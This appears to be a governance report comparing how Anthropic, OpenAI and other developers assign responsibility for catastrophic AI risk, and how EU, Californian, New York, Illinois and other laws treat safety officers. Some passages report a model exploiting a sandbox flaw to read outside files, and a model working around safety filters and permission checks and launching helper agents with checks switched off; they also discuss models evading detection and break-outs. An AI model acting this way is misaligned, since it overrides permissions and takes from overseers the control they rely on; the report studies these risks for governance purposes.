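OpenAI divides the subject this way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a severe risk and describes the tiers for it as largely exploratory. A Tier 2 model, for instance, can reliably avoid detection across several kinds of test. But the practical barrier against break-outs appears in the security section. OpenAI runs models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and restricts their outgoing connections by default. It lists these measures under "insider threats", next to employee screening.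 Treating a model as a potential insider threat is reasonable, but it makes the security team responsible for the sandbox and leaves the question of the model's intentions to the safety team.

OpenAI also has two incident plans, one for AI safety and one for cybersecurity. If a model broke into another company's systems, both could apply. OpenAI has not published a rule on which plan it would then follow or which officer would take charge.

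The mandate of Anthropic's RSO more clearly covers sabotage by the model itself, whether deliberate or inadvertent, because the RSP's threshold for AI systems in high-stakes settings concerns this danger and Risk Reports must cover it. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations therefore affected a rating that the RSO and the chief executive approve, although the RSP has no cyber threshold.

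The September system card describes a smaller case, in which an outside testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The flaw was a security problem, but the severity rating depended partly on what the model was trying to do, and the card's summary does not identify who made that judgement.

### Physical risk

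The physical risk safety officers know best is a weapon made with a model's help. Anthropic has one threshold for models that can help with known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold but, with some uncertainty, not the higher one. OpenAI has similar tiers. At both companies, these decisions go through the main approval process, so the mandate clearly covers this risk.

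Mandates cover nuclear and radiological weapons less clearly. The RSP has no threshold for them, though the FCF includes them among the threats it assesses. OpenAI (2026) says it concentrates on biological and chemical threats. It explains that a nuclear weapon requires scarce material and classified knowledge, and that nobody can study the danger fully outside a classified setting. A safety officer without access to secret information can therefore be formally responsible for this risk but unable to assess it. OpenAI plans to work with national security officials on the problem.

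Cyberattacks can cause physical harm. An attacker who remotely takes over the controls of a waterworks, for example, can poison or cut off a town's water supply. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic designed the filters on Claude Fable 5 to block requests for "cyber-physical sabotage" and for some security assessments of industrial control systems. A company that assigns risks by the method of attack will treat such sabotage as a cyber matter, while one that assigns them by the harm might give it to the people who assess physical dangers. In practice, companies seem to go by the method, so at Anthropic the FCF applies.

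The physical security of data centres is mainly the security team's responsibility. Network encryption would not stop somebody from walking out with a storage drive. OpenAI's security programme includes access controls and inspections at its hosting sites. However, frontier developers often rent computing power, in which case the supplier employs the guards. Anthropic therefore uses contracts that require suppliers hosting its data or infrastructure to have a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certificates. The RSO's duty to review major contracts for consistency with the RSP could give the RSO a say in these terms, but Anthropic does not mention data centres when it describes that duty.

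Neither company makes its safety officer responsible for workplace accidents, though most people outside the industry would expect a "safety officer" to handle them. If an electrician gets hurt in a data centre, the employer is accountable under ordinary occupational safety law. The omission is sensible, since knowing how to assess a model's knowledge of virology doesn't help with high-voltage equipment. An accident would come closer to the mandate if a model had caused it, for example by controlling laboratory equipment wrongly. OpenAI's definition of CBRN risk includes "accidents" as well as attacks, but only on a scale that could cause severe harm.

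### Operational risk

Banks use the term operational risk for losses from failed processes, people, systems or outside events, but the term is rare in safety frameworks. The most important example in an AI company is its own use of its models, because employees may give an AI system access to code, computing power and research that no customer would get.

Anthropic includes some of this in the RSO's work. Its Risk Reports must cover, at a minimum, every internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The September system card reports that monitoring of internal use caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue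 a goal of its own. Ignoring permissions still matters when the model does it to be helpful, and even a tiny percentage can add up in a company where models do much of the work.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has released and "in some cases" to internal models, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers more, because it requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. An internal model below that level may fall outside both documents unless there is a risk that it gets around oversight.

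For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against insiders by restricting what even their most privileged staff can do with internal tools, "up to and including the company's CEO". At Anthropic, the RSO would be the obvious person to enforce such a restriction, but this is awkward because the RSO shares decisions with the CEO and may owe the job to them.

Failed safeguards are another operational risk. A filter may stop working after a software update, or a team may switch off monitoring to fix a technical problem and forget to turn it back on. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it commits to following that description, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy departures from it. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy to the RSO, and there is a separate emergency channel for harmful uses of the company's services. OpenAI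 has response teams that investigate the cause and extent of a failure, but its framework does not specify which post leads them.

Staffing gets the least attention, although every other safeguard depends on it. For example, Anthropic's first policy called for a comprehensive assessment every three months, but in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six because teams had been running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. Anthropic's RSO oversees resources, so a shortage of testers falls within the RSO's mandate. OpenAI's framework gives no named post an equivalent duty. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, treats allocating resources as part of a company's responsibility for risk.

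### What the law counts as catastrophic or systemic

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines what the framework must cover, and a risk must satisfy both parts of that definition.

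One part is met when there is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The other is met when the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

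The definition in California's law can apply to a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, such as an attack on a power grid. If a gang directs the model at every step, the attack has human supervision and may fall outside the definition, even if the damage is the same. A company could therefore comply with this part of the law and still have no one in charge of the risk that criminals will use AI as a hacking tool, which is the most common fear about AI and hacking.

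The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. The Code of Practice specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Its description of cyber offence includes lowering the barriers for malicious people, so it covers attacks whether or not a human directs them. Companies that follow the Code must also look for other systemic risks.

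The AI Act separately requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty covers both the theft of model weights and data-centre security, and it applies whether or not a particular theft would cause deaths. Other laws cover workplace accidents.

OpenAI has combined the definitions, taking its four groups of risk and much of its wording on cyber offence from the Code and placing California's list of crimes under loss of control. Its examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses but omit California's reference to serious injuries. The omission does not necessarily narrow what OpenAI assesses, because it introduces the figures with "including". The four groups also leave out mental health, which OpenAI has added to the concerns of its Head of Preparedness.

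Anthropic states that its RSP does not adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk. The RSP uses the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that caused $2 billion in damage could meet California's standard for harm but fall far short of Anthropic's. This may help explain why cyberattacks appear in the FCF but not in the RSP. It also means that Anthropic's safety officer, who has the strongest written powers in the industry, has a mandate that formally begins at a much higher level of harm than California's law does.

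### Risks and posts compared

The table shows the posts or bodies that the companies' public documents link to each risk. "Gap" means no named post has a clear duty, and "overlap" means more than one has a claim and the companies have published no rule for choosing between them.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap or overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using a model for cyberattacks | FCF applies; no officer named; RSO only on a broad reading | SAG advises, chief executive decides | Gap at Anthropic |
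| Theft of model weights | Security team protects; RSO and chief executive judge the protection | Security programme protects; SAG reviews safeguards | Overlap at both |
| Model entering outside systems | RSO and chief executive assess the model; security team contains it | Safety staff assess the model; security staff run the sandbox | Overlap at both |
| Chemical and biological weapons | RSO and chief executive | SAG advises, chief executive decides | Clear |
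| Nuclear and radiological weapons | FCF applies; no officer named | Included in the framework; threat models still in development | Gap at both |
| Harmful manipulation | FCF applies; no officer named | Mainly monitoring after release; no officer named | Gap at both |
| Physical security of data centres | Security team, partly through suppliers' contracts | Security programme | Overlap with suppliers |
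| Workplace accidents | Employer's ordinary legal duty | Employer's ordinary legal duty | Outside the mandate |
| Internal use of models | RSO and chief executive, for the riskier models | SAG for Critical models; other cases only in part | Partial gap at OpenAI |
| Failed safeguards | RSO receives reports of policy breaches | Response teams; no leader named | Gap at OpenAI |
| Staffing of safety work | RSO oversees resources | No post named | Gap at OpenAI |

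Some of these gaps may exist only in the published documents. Anthropic surely has people who decide what its cyber filters should block, and OpenAI has managers who hire testers. But unless the companies publish these duties, an outsider can't tell whether someone neglected the work or was never assigned it.

### One officer or two?

The overlaps are a reason to put one officer in charge of everything. Suppose the security team knows of a small flaw in a practice network and considers it harmless because no outsider can reach it. The safety team, which assumes the network is sealed, uses it to test a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. Each team's decision is reasonable given what it knew. An officer responsible for both teams would be more likely to put the facts together, and could not blame another department for a failure.

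A single officer could also compare risks when money is short. A million dollars might do more good spent on protecting model weights than on another round of biological tests, but two chiefs with separate budgets will each tend to defend their own budget.

However, the jobs of CISO and safety officer require different knowledge and move at different speeds. A CISO deals with intruders and software flaws every day, and established standards let auditors check much of the work. A safety officer spends more time on uncertain judgements about what a determined person could do with a model. If one person had both jobs, urgent security work would probably displace the slower work of assessing models.

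Separating the RSO from the head of security also lets one officer check the other. The RSO has to judge whether Anthropic's security is good enough for the danger posed by the model under review. An RSO who also ran the security team would be judging their own work. The same concern already arises when a chief science officer approves models.

Security and safety can also conflict, because restricting who knows a company's secrets improves security but leaves fewer people to criticise and improve safety decisions. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all regular-clearance employees and promised them to at least 200 people instead, citing highly sensitive information and the company's growth. There are good reasons for the change, but it reduces the number of people who can spot a mistake. If a company has separate chiefs for security and safety, one of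 them has a reason to object to such a trade-off, whereas a single officer could decide it without anyone else hearing the arguments.

Separate posts therefore seem better, provided the companies decide in advance who leads when a risk falls under both. Break-outs need such a rule most, because a model that has got into another company's network may keep acting while two departments work out who is responsible. The safety officer is the better choice to lead, with the CISO in charge of containment, because the company must still decide whether to keep using the model after the sandbox is repaired. Anthropic could close its gap on cyberattacks even more easily, by adding one sentence to the RSP that extends the RSO's power of approval to every risk in the FCF.

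## Which laws require a company to name someone responsible?

No law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires a frontier developer to appoint a safety officer and publish that person's name. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest by describing an executive who monitors severe risks and has no responsibility for research or products, but signing the code is voluntary, and signatories may organise the work differently. The American state laws mostly require companies to describe how they govern themselves. China collects the name of a person responsible for the security of a company's algorithms through a registration system designed mainly with online content in mind.

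### The four responsibilities in the EU Code

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify who in the company must do this. Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires every signatory of its safety and security chapter to assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Together, these amount to the three lines model with board oversight added.

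Oversight means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and limiting systemic risk. A company can assign this oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.

The Code assigns ownership of a risk to the executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risks of the models they build and can delegate parts of this work to the managers of particular research areas or products. They also manage the response to serious incidents, so if a model broke into another company's network, the risk owner would take charge rather than the safety officer.

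The Code's closest equivalent to a safety officer is the executive in charge of support and monitoring. At least one member of top management helps the owners, checks their work and conducts risk assessments. The Code gives a chief risk officer and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as examples. This person must not also be responsible for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development.

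A head of internal audit, or someone similar, provides assurance by telling the board or independent body whether the company's processes are adequate. An internal audit function and, where appropriate, outside reviewers support this person.

Suppose tests show that a new model can take over the controls of a power station. The head of research has to reduce the danger, perhaps by retraining the model. The monitoring executive assesses how much danger remains and can disagree with the head of research. The head of audit checks that the assessment followed the company's written procedure, and the board committee can question all three. But Measure 8.1 does not give the monitoring executive power to block the release.

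### A presumption rather than a ban

The Code requires signatories to define all four responsibilities clearly and allocate them across the levels of the company in a way that suits its structure. A company that fills the posts as described above, including by separating risk monitoring from research, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. A company that lets one person run research and monitor its risks may still comply, but it has to persuade the EU's AI Office, which supervises these providers, that its arrangement is good enough.

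The difference matters for Anthropic. If Jared Kaplan is still both Responsible Scaling Officer and chief science officer, Anthropic could hardly rely on the presumption by presenting him as its monitoring executive, since a chief science officer presumably has some responsibility for research. It could give the monitoring job to someone else, or argue that a founder with a share in the final decision controls risk better than an independent executive who can only object. The Code leaves room for that argument, but the drafters' evident preference for separate roles would weigh against it.

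It is also unclear how senior the monitoring executive must be. Samwald and colleagues define the "management body" as a corporate organ appointed under national law, which suggests the top of the company. But one of their two examples is a vice president, and large American companies have many vice presidents far below the top. A company could take the example as permission to appoint someone with a grand title and little influence. The AI Office would do well to follow the definition rather than the example.

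Smaller companies have lighter requirements. They can give oversight primarily to one board member, and they need at least one person in executive management whose job includes monitoring. The text for smaller companies does not repeat the bar on running research or products, so a start-up's founder could apparently do the monitoring while also running research or products.

### Money, staff, information and computing power

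Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of resources to everyone who holds one of the four responsibilities. These resources must include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. The Code introduces this list with "including", which its glossary treats as marking a minimum, so a company must provide every resource on it.

Computing power belongs on the list because testing a large model takes a lot of it, and researchers need the same machines to train the next model. An executive who has to ask the head of research for computing time is not very independent of that person. Access to information is also worth putting in writing. Companies increasingly restrict who may know about their strongest models, and a monitoring executive outside the restricted group would have to assess risks from summaries.

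Measure 8.2 requires resources "appropriate" for the risks but sets no amounts, and the company's own managers are the first to judge what is appropriate. It is still clearer than the duty to oversee resources that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gives its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

### What "voluntary" means

The chairs who led the drafting call the Code "a voluntary tool" for complying with the AI Act, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But a provider must meet the Act's duties on systemic risk whether or not it signs the Code.

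A signatory can cite the Code when the AI Office examines its compliance, and the AI Office can ask whether the company has carried out Measures 8.1 and 8.2. However, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's stated objectives. A provider that does not sign has no duty to assign the four responsibilities, but the AI Act requires it to show that it complies by some other adequate means. Non-signatories probably need something like the four responsibilities anyway, because it would be difficult to show that a company manages systemic risk properly if nobody there has the job of managing it.

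Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it accepted Measure 8.1 but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

The drafters wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models could exceed this threshold within a few years. They urged the European Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models. An executive whose only job is monitoring catastrophic risk makes sense at OpenAI but would be hard to justify at a small company with an unremarkable model.

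### How the signatories' frameworks compare

Each signatory must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. It must publish only a summary, which may omit sensitive commercial information, and only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company may therefore have a monitoring executive even if its public framework doesn't identify one.

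OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers oversight fairly well, since it gives that role to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited for EU purposes. It is vaguer about ownership, because OpenAI assigns this to two companies, whereas the presumption in the Code depends on particular executives. OpenAI names no executive responsible for monitoring. The Head of Preparedness and Saachi Jain, the head of safety, would be natural candidates, but it is unclear whether either belongs to top management in the Code's sense. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does much of the monitoring, but it would not satisfy the presumption by itself, because the Code requires at least one individual executive.

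Anthropic's public documents cover more of the four responsibilities. The board's safety and risk committee could provide oversight, and the yearly outside review is a form of assurance. The RSO, who shares the final decision with the chief executive, seems to be responsible for monitoring and part of ownership.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have also signed the Code. Their 2025 frameworks, which they may have revised since, each meet different parts of it. Google DeepMind's internal councils could fill the Code's oversight role if they were independent, which is doubtful when their members are employees. A council would not satisfy the Code's presumption for monitoring. Microsoft's executive officers in charge of AI governance look closer to the monitoring executive, if they do not also run research or products. However, they decide on releases, so they would partly be monitoring their own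 decisions. Amazon's chief security officer could do the monitoring, but the company's framework does not assign it specifically to that post.

xAI is the reverse case, with risk owners but no equally clear counterpart to the monitoring executive. None of these companies has published a chart that puts a name or even a title next to each of the four responsibilities. Such a chart would take up half a page.

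### California requires a description

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

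The statute does not require the company to appoint an officer, or to identify one if it has one. A statement that a committee of senior staff meets monthly to review compliance would describe a governance practice. The omission was deliberate. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

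SB 53 can turn a voluntary post into a legal obligation, because a large developer must "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes. If the framework requires a safety officer to approve every release, the company breaks the law by releasing a model without that approval. If the company abolishes the post and this materially changes the framework, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

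This gives companies a reason to keep mandates vague, because a detailed mandate creates many duties that a company could later violate, while a sentence about "senior leadership" creates hardly any. OpenAI's framework, for example, states no duty for the Head of Preparedness, so OpenAI could probably leave the post empty for a year without breaching the framework.

Anthropic's position is more complicated, since it promises in its RSP to maintain an RSO but treats its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) as its main document for legal purposes. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. That is broad enough to include the RSP, but Anthropic could argue that only the FCF, which it published to comply with the law, binds it. The RSO would still have some legal protection, because SB 53 also forbids materially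 false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and claiming to have an RSO when the post was vacant might well be one.

### What New York took out

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) went further. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required every large developer to have a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". A developer might have been able to give a job title instead of a person's name, but the duty would still have been assigned in writing to someone senior.

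The duty would also have been heavy, because the same Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The designated people would presumably have had to ensure compliance with this prohibition too, which they could not have done just by checking that the company had published the right documents.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought the Act into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

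The amending bill, in the version printed by the New York State Senate (2026), replaces the original article with a new one. The new article drops the requirement to designate senior personnel and the prohibition on deploying unreasonably risky models. It uses California's wording about internal governance practices, with one small difference. A company in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while a company in California must describe only how it "approaches" them. A New York regulator might use those words to demand more than a sentence about senior leadership.

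Hochul objected to the bill as a whole, so her objection is not evidence that anyone thought the personnel clause was a bad idea. The clause was one of the more specific ones in the original, and it seems to have disappeared because California had nothing like it.

New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must contain the names and contact details of a first, second and third contact. The first contact is responsible for receiving official inquiries about the Act. None of the three needs any authority over safety, so a company could name its lawyers. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but not their contacts.

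### Illinois sends an auditor to look

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Most of it follows the California and New York laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the clause on internal governance practices and requires three contacts like New York's, but companies must renew the statement every year instead of every two. The contacts are due from January 2027, and the framework and audits follow in January 2028.

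The audits bring back part of what New York removed. In a yearly report, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. The Act does not order the company to designate anyone, but an auditor who finds no senior person in charge must say so in the report. The company must then publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The permitted grounds for redaction, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, would not obviously cover the absence of a safety officer.

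The word "empowerment" may be the most useful in the clause, because an auditor who takes it seriously would have to ask whether the officer can see the test results, has enough staff and can get a decision changed. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), also expects auditors to examine whether such officers have the authority and resources to do their jobs. It suggests that companies might formally designate a "chief AI safety officer or equivalent role", set up board oversight and write procedures for escalating incidents. Advice like this could lead companies to create the post sooner than a statute would, since the same few companies fall under all three state laws and are unlikely to create an officer for Illinois alone.

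There are two reasons to be cautious about the audit. First, the Act penalises a company for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, but not for having weak internal controls, so a bad finding about an officer's powers would mainly embarrass the company. Second, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids the two from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result. These precautions are sensible, but financial auditing has shown that they don't remove an auditor's wish to keep a client.

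The Act requires the lead auditor to sign the assessment report and certify its results. No one at the developer has to sign anything comparable.

### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would create one. He introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill has nearly the same governance clause as the state laws (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The clause would require a large developer to explain in its framework how it implements "internal governance practices", but it does not mention a post or a person.

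The bill could also lead the largest developers to put a senior person in charge of safety. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would count as "very large". Licensed outside organisations would assess whether these developers' governance policies and practices are adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. An assessor could reasonably conclude that a company without a senior person in charge of safety does not meet this standard, although the bill does not require that conclusion.

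The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* highlights the FRONTIER Act's public registry of large developers, which would disclose their owners. The bill would also create a senior government post, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), this official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the assessors. It would at least be clear who is responsible for AI safety on the government's side.

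Anthropic has published its own legislative proposal, but it binds no one, including Anthropic, unless a legislature adopts it.

### Laws that do collect a name

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people to appoint a data protection officer and give the officer's contact details to the authorities. They may not dismiss the officer for doing the job. The EU's AI Act does not require an equivalent officer for systemic risk. It requires only that a provider based outside the EU appoint an authorised representative inside it. This representative, which can be a company, keeps the documents and deals with the AI Office.

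South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, similarly requires foreign AI companies above a certain size to designate a domestic agent and report the choice to the science ministry. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks and set up a system for handling safety incidents, but the provision on those models does not require them to appoint an officer to run it. The Act also requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and energy. That duty depends on how people use a system, so it can apply to a hospital's modest diagnostic tool and not to a far more capable general model.

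China goes further than either. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to designate a person in charge of network security, a role similar to that of a chief information security officer (CISO). Rules in force since March 2022 require providers of recommendation algorithms to take responsibility for algorithm security and employ suitable specialists. Providers with the power to influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, and later rules extended registration to generative AI services. Providers name the person responsible for algorithm security on the registration form, so the state knows whom to contact.

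The Chinese post is a weaker precedent than it may seem. The same Chinese word means both "safety" and "security", and the rules behind the registry deal with matters such as illegal content, personal data and fraud. An officer could meet all the registry's requirements without ever considering whether a model might help somebody build a biological weapon. China does show that asking every provider for a name is administratively simple.

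The table sorts the rules by what they require. "Function" means a company must assign the work to someone but need not publish who that person is.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the company must do | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Appoint an EU representative if based outside the EU | Named representative; no safety officer |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 8.1 | In force for signatories | Assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | Function required |
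| California SB 53 | In force | Describe internal governance practices | Disclosure only |
| New York RAISE Act, original text | Replaced | Designate senior personnel responsible for compliance | Function required |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | In force from January 2027 | Describe governance practices in detail; name three contacts | Disclosure only, plus named contacts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Contacts from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Describe governance practices; name three contacts; let an auditor assess the designation of senior personnel | Disclosure and audit, plus named contacts |
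| US FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Describe governance practices, under the clause on frameworks | Disclosure in that clause |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | Designate a domestic agent, if foreign and above a certain size | Named representative |
| China's algorithm registration | In force | Give the name of the person responsible for algorithm security | Named person required |

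## How does guidance widen or narrow a mandate?

A safety officer's duties can change without a new statute. The company can revise its safety framework, the officer can reinterpret the existing text, a regulator can issue rules or guidance, and the company can make promises to a government. Anthropic's revisions have had the clearest effect so far, because they rewrote the duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Promises to the White House have added work at six companies without assigning it to any officer.

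### Who can amend the policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve every change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. If the two must propose changes jointly, as the wording suggests, the RSO could block an amendment that weakened the role, and the chief executive could keep the RSO's proposals from reaching the board.

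OpenAI lets management decide on changes to its Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same process as its advice on a release. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, therefore decides both whether a model meets the framework's requirements and whether to change them, though the board can reverse these decisions.

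Anthropic's procedure is stricter, but it has not prevented large or frequent changes. The board approved five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, including the rewrite that dropped the pause commitment. The procedure does ensure that the directors know about changes and share responsibility for them.

Anthropic's rule on board approval covers changes to the RSP but does not mention its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The RSP requires the company to maintain this public list of safety goals, which the company does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 19 October the company removed a goal about its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The goal was to find ways around the filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic had met the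 goal nearly three months early, so removing it was harmless. But the company could drop a difficult goal in the same way. The main restraint is its promise to "strive to avoid" lowering goals simply because it can't reach them.

### What the RSO gained and lost

Version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, listed seven duties for the RSO. Version 3.0 reduced them to six in February 2026, and later versions have kept that list. The table compares version 2.2 with the current text.

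| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Effect on the RSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the post | Reduce catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy | Implement the policy | Narrower |
| Decisions to approve | Training and deployment | Development and deployment | Wider |
| Model just below a danger threshold | RSO may limit further training | No equivalent | Power lost |
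| Temporary substitutes for required safeguards | RSO and chief executive may approve them | No equivalent | Power lost |
| Telling the board about serious breaches | RSO's duty | Company's duty | Duty lost |
| Staff reports of breaches | Go to the RSO, with a route to the board if they concern the RSO | Staff can choose another recipient | Duty shared |
| Unclear wording | RSO or chief executive decides; company aims to clarify it in the next version | RSO makes "judgment calls" | Wider, with less follow-up |
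| Redactions in public reports | No equivalent | RSO can declare that a report omits too much | Power gained |

The new description of the post's purpose may matter most. The officer used to be responsible for "reducing catastrophic risk," which was a reason to act on dangers the policy had overlooked. Now that the job is to implement the policy, the officer can more easily treat such dangers as someone else's responsibility.

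Anthropic gave the RSO alone the power to limit training. This power was small but unusual, because the RSO's other main decisions on models also required the chief executive. If tests placed a model just below a threshold, the RSO could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency.

The board also gets somewhat less advance notice. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO had to tell the board and the LTBT about a decision to deploy a model "before moving forward". Since version 3.0, they have had to do so promptly after approving a Risk Report.

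Some of the losses improve accountability. Staff who suspect a breach can now report it to an executive who does not work for the RSO, which is useful if the RSO is a friend of the person they suspect. Directors receive quarterly updates on reports of breaches, whether or not an investigation confirms them.

The four smaller revisions of 2026 left the RSO's duties unchanged but altered the conditions for carrying them out. Version 3.2 strengthened outside checks the most. It let the LTBT demand an external review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers, where previously Anthropic only had to consult it on that choice. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted something and, where possible, briefly explain why.

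Version 3.1 shows why the texts are worth comparing as well as the announcements. On its website, Anthropic described two minor clarifications, to a threshold and to its freedom to pause, along with edits for style. The change log lists a third subject, the use of internal feedback on Risk Reports. Anthropic promised comments from "separate internal reviewers" in version 3.0, but in the current policy it promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". A company can satisfy the newer wording by asking the drafters' colleagues.

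### Giving up unconditional commitments

If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were impossible, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which safeguards were missing. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Version 3.0 replaced these rules with a distinction between what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry.

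The old commitments were less absolute than they looked. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, conceded in *responsible scaling policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

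Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it said its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Second, it blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, it argued that no company could provide some of the higher safeguards alone, citing RAND's finding that the strongest level of protection for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promises by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

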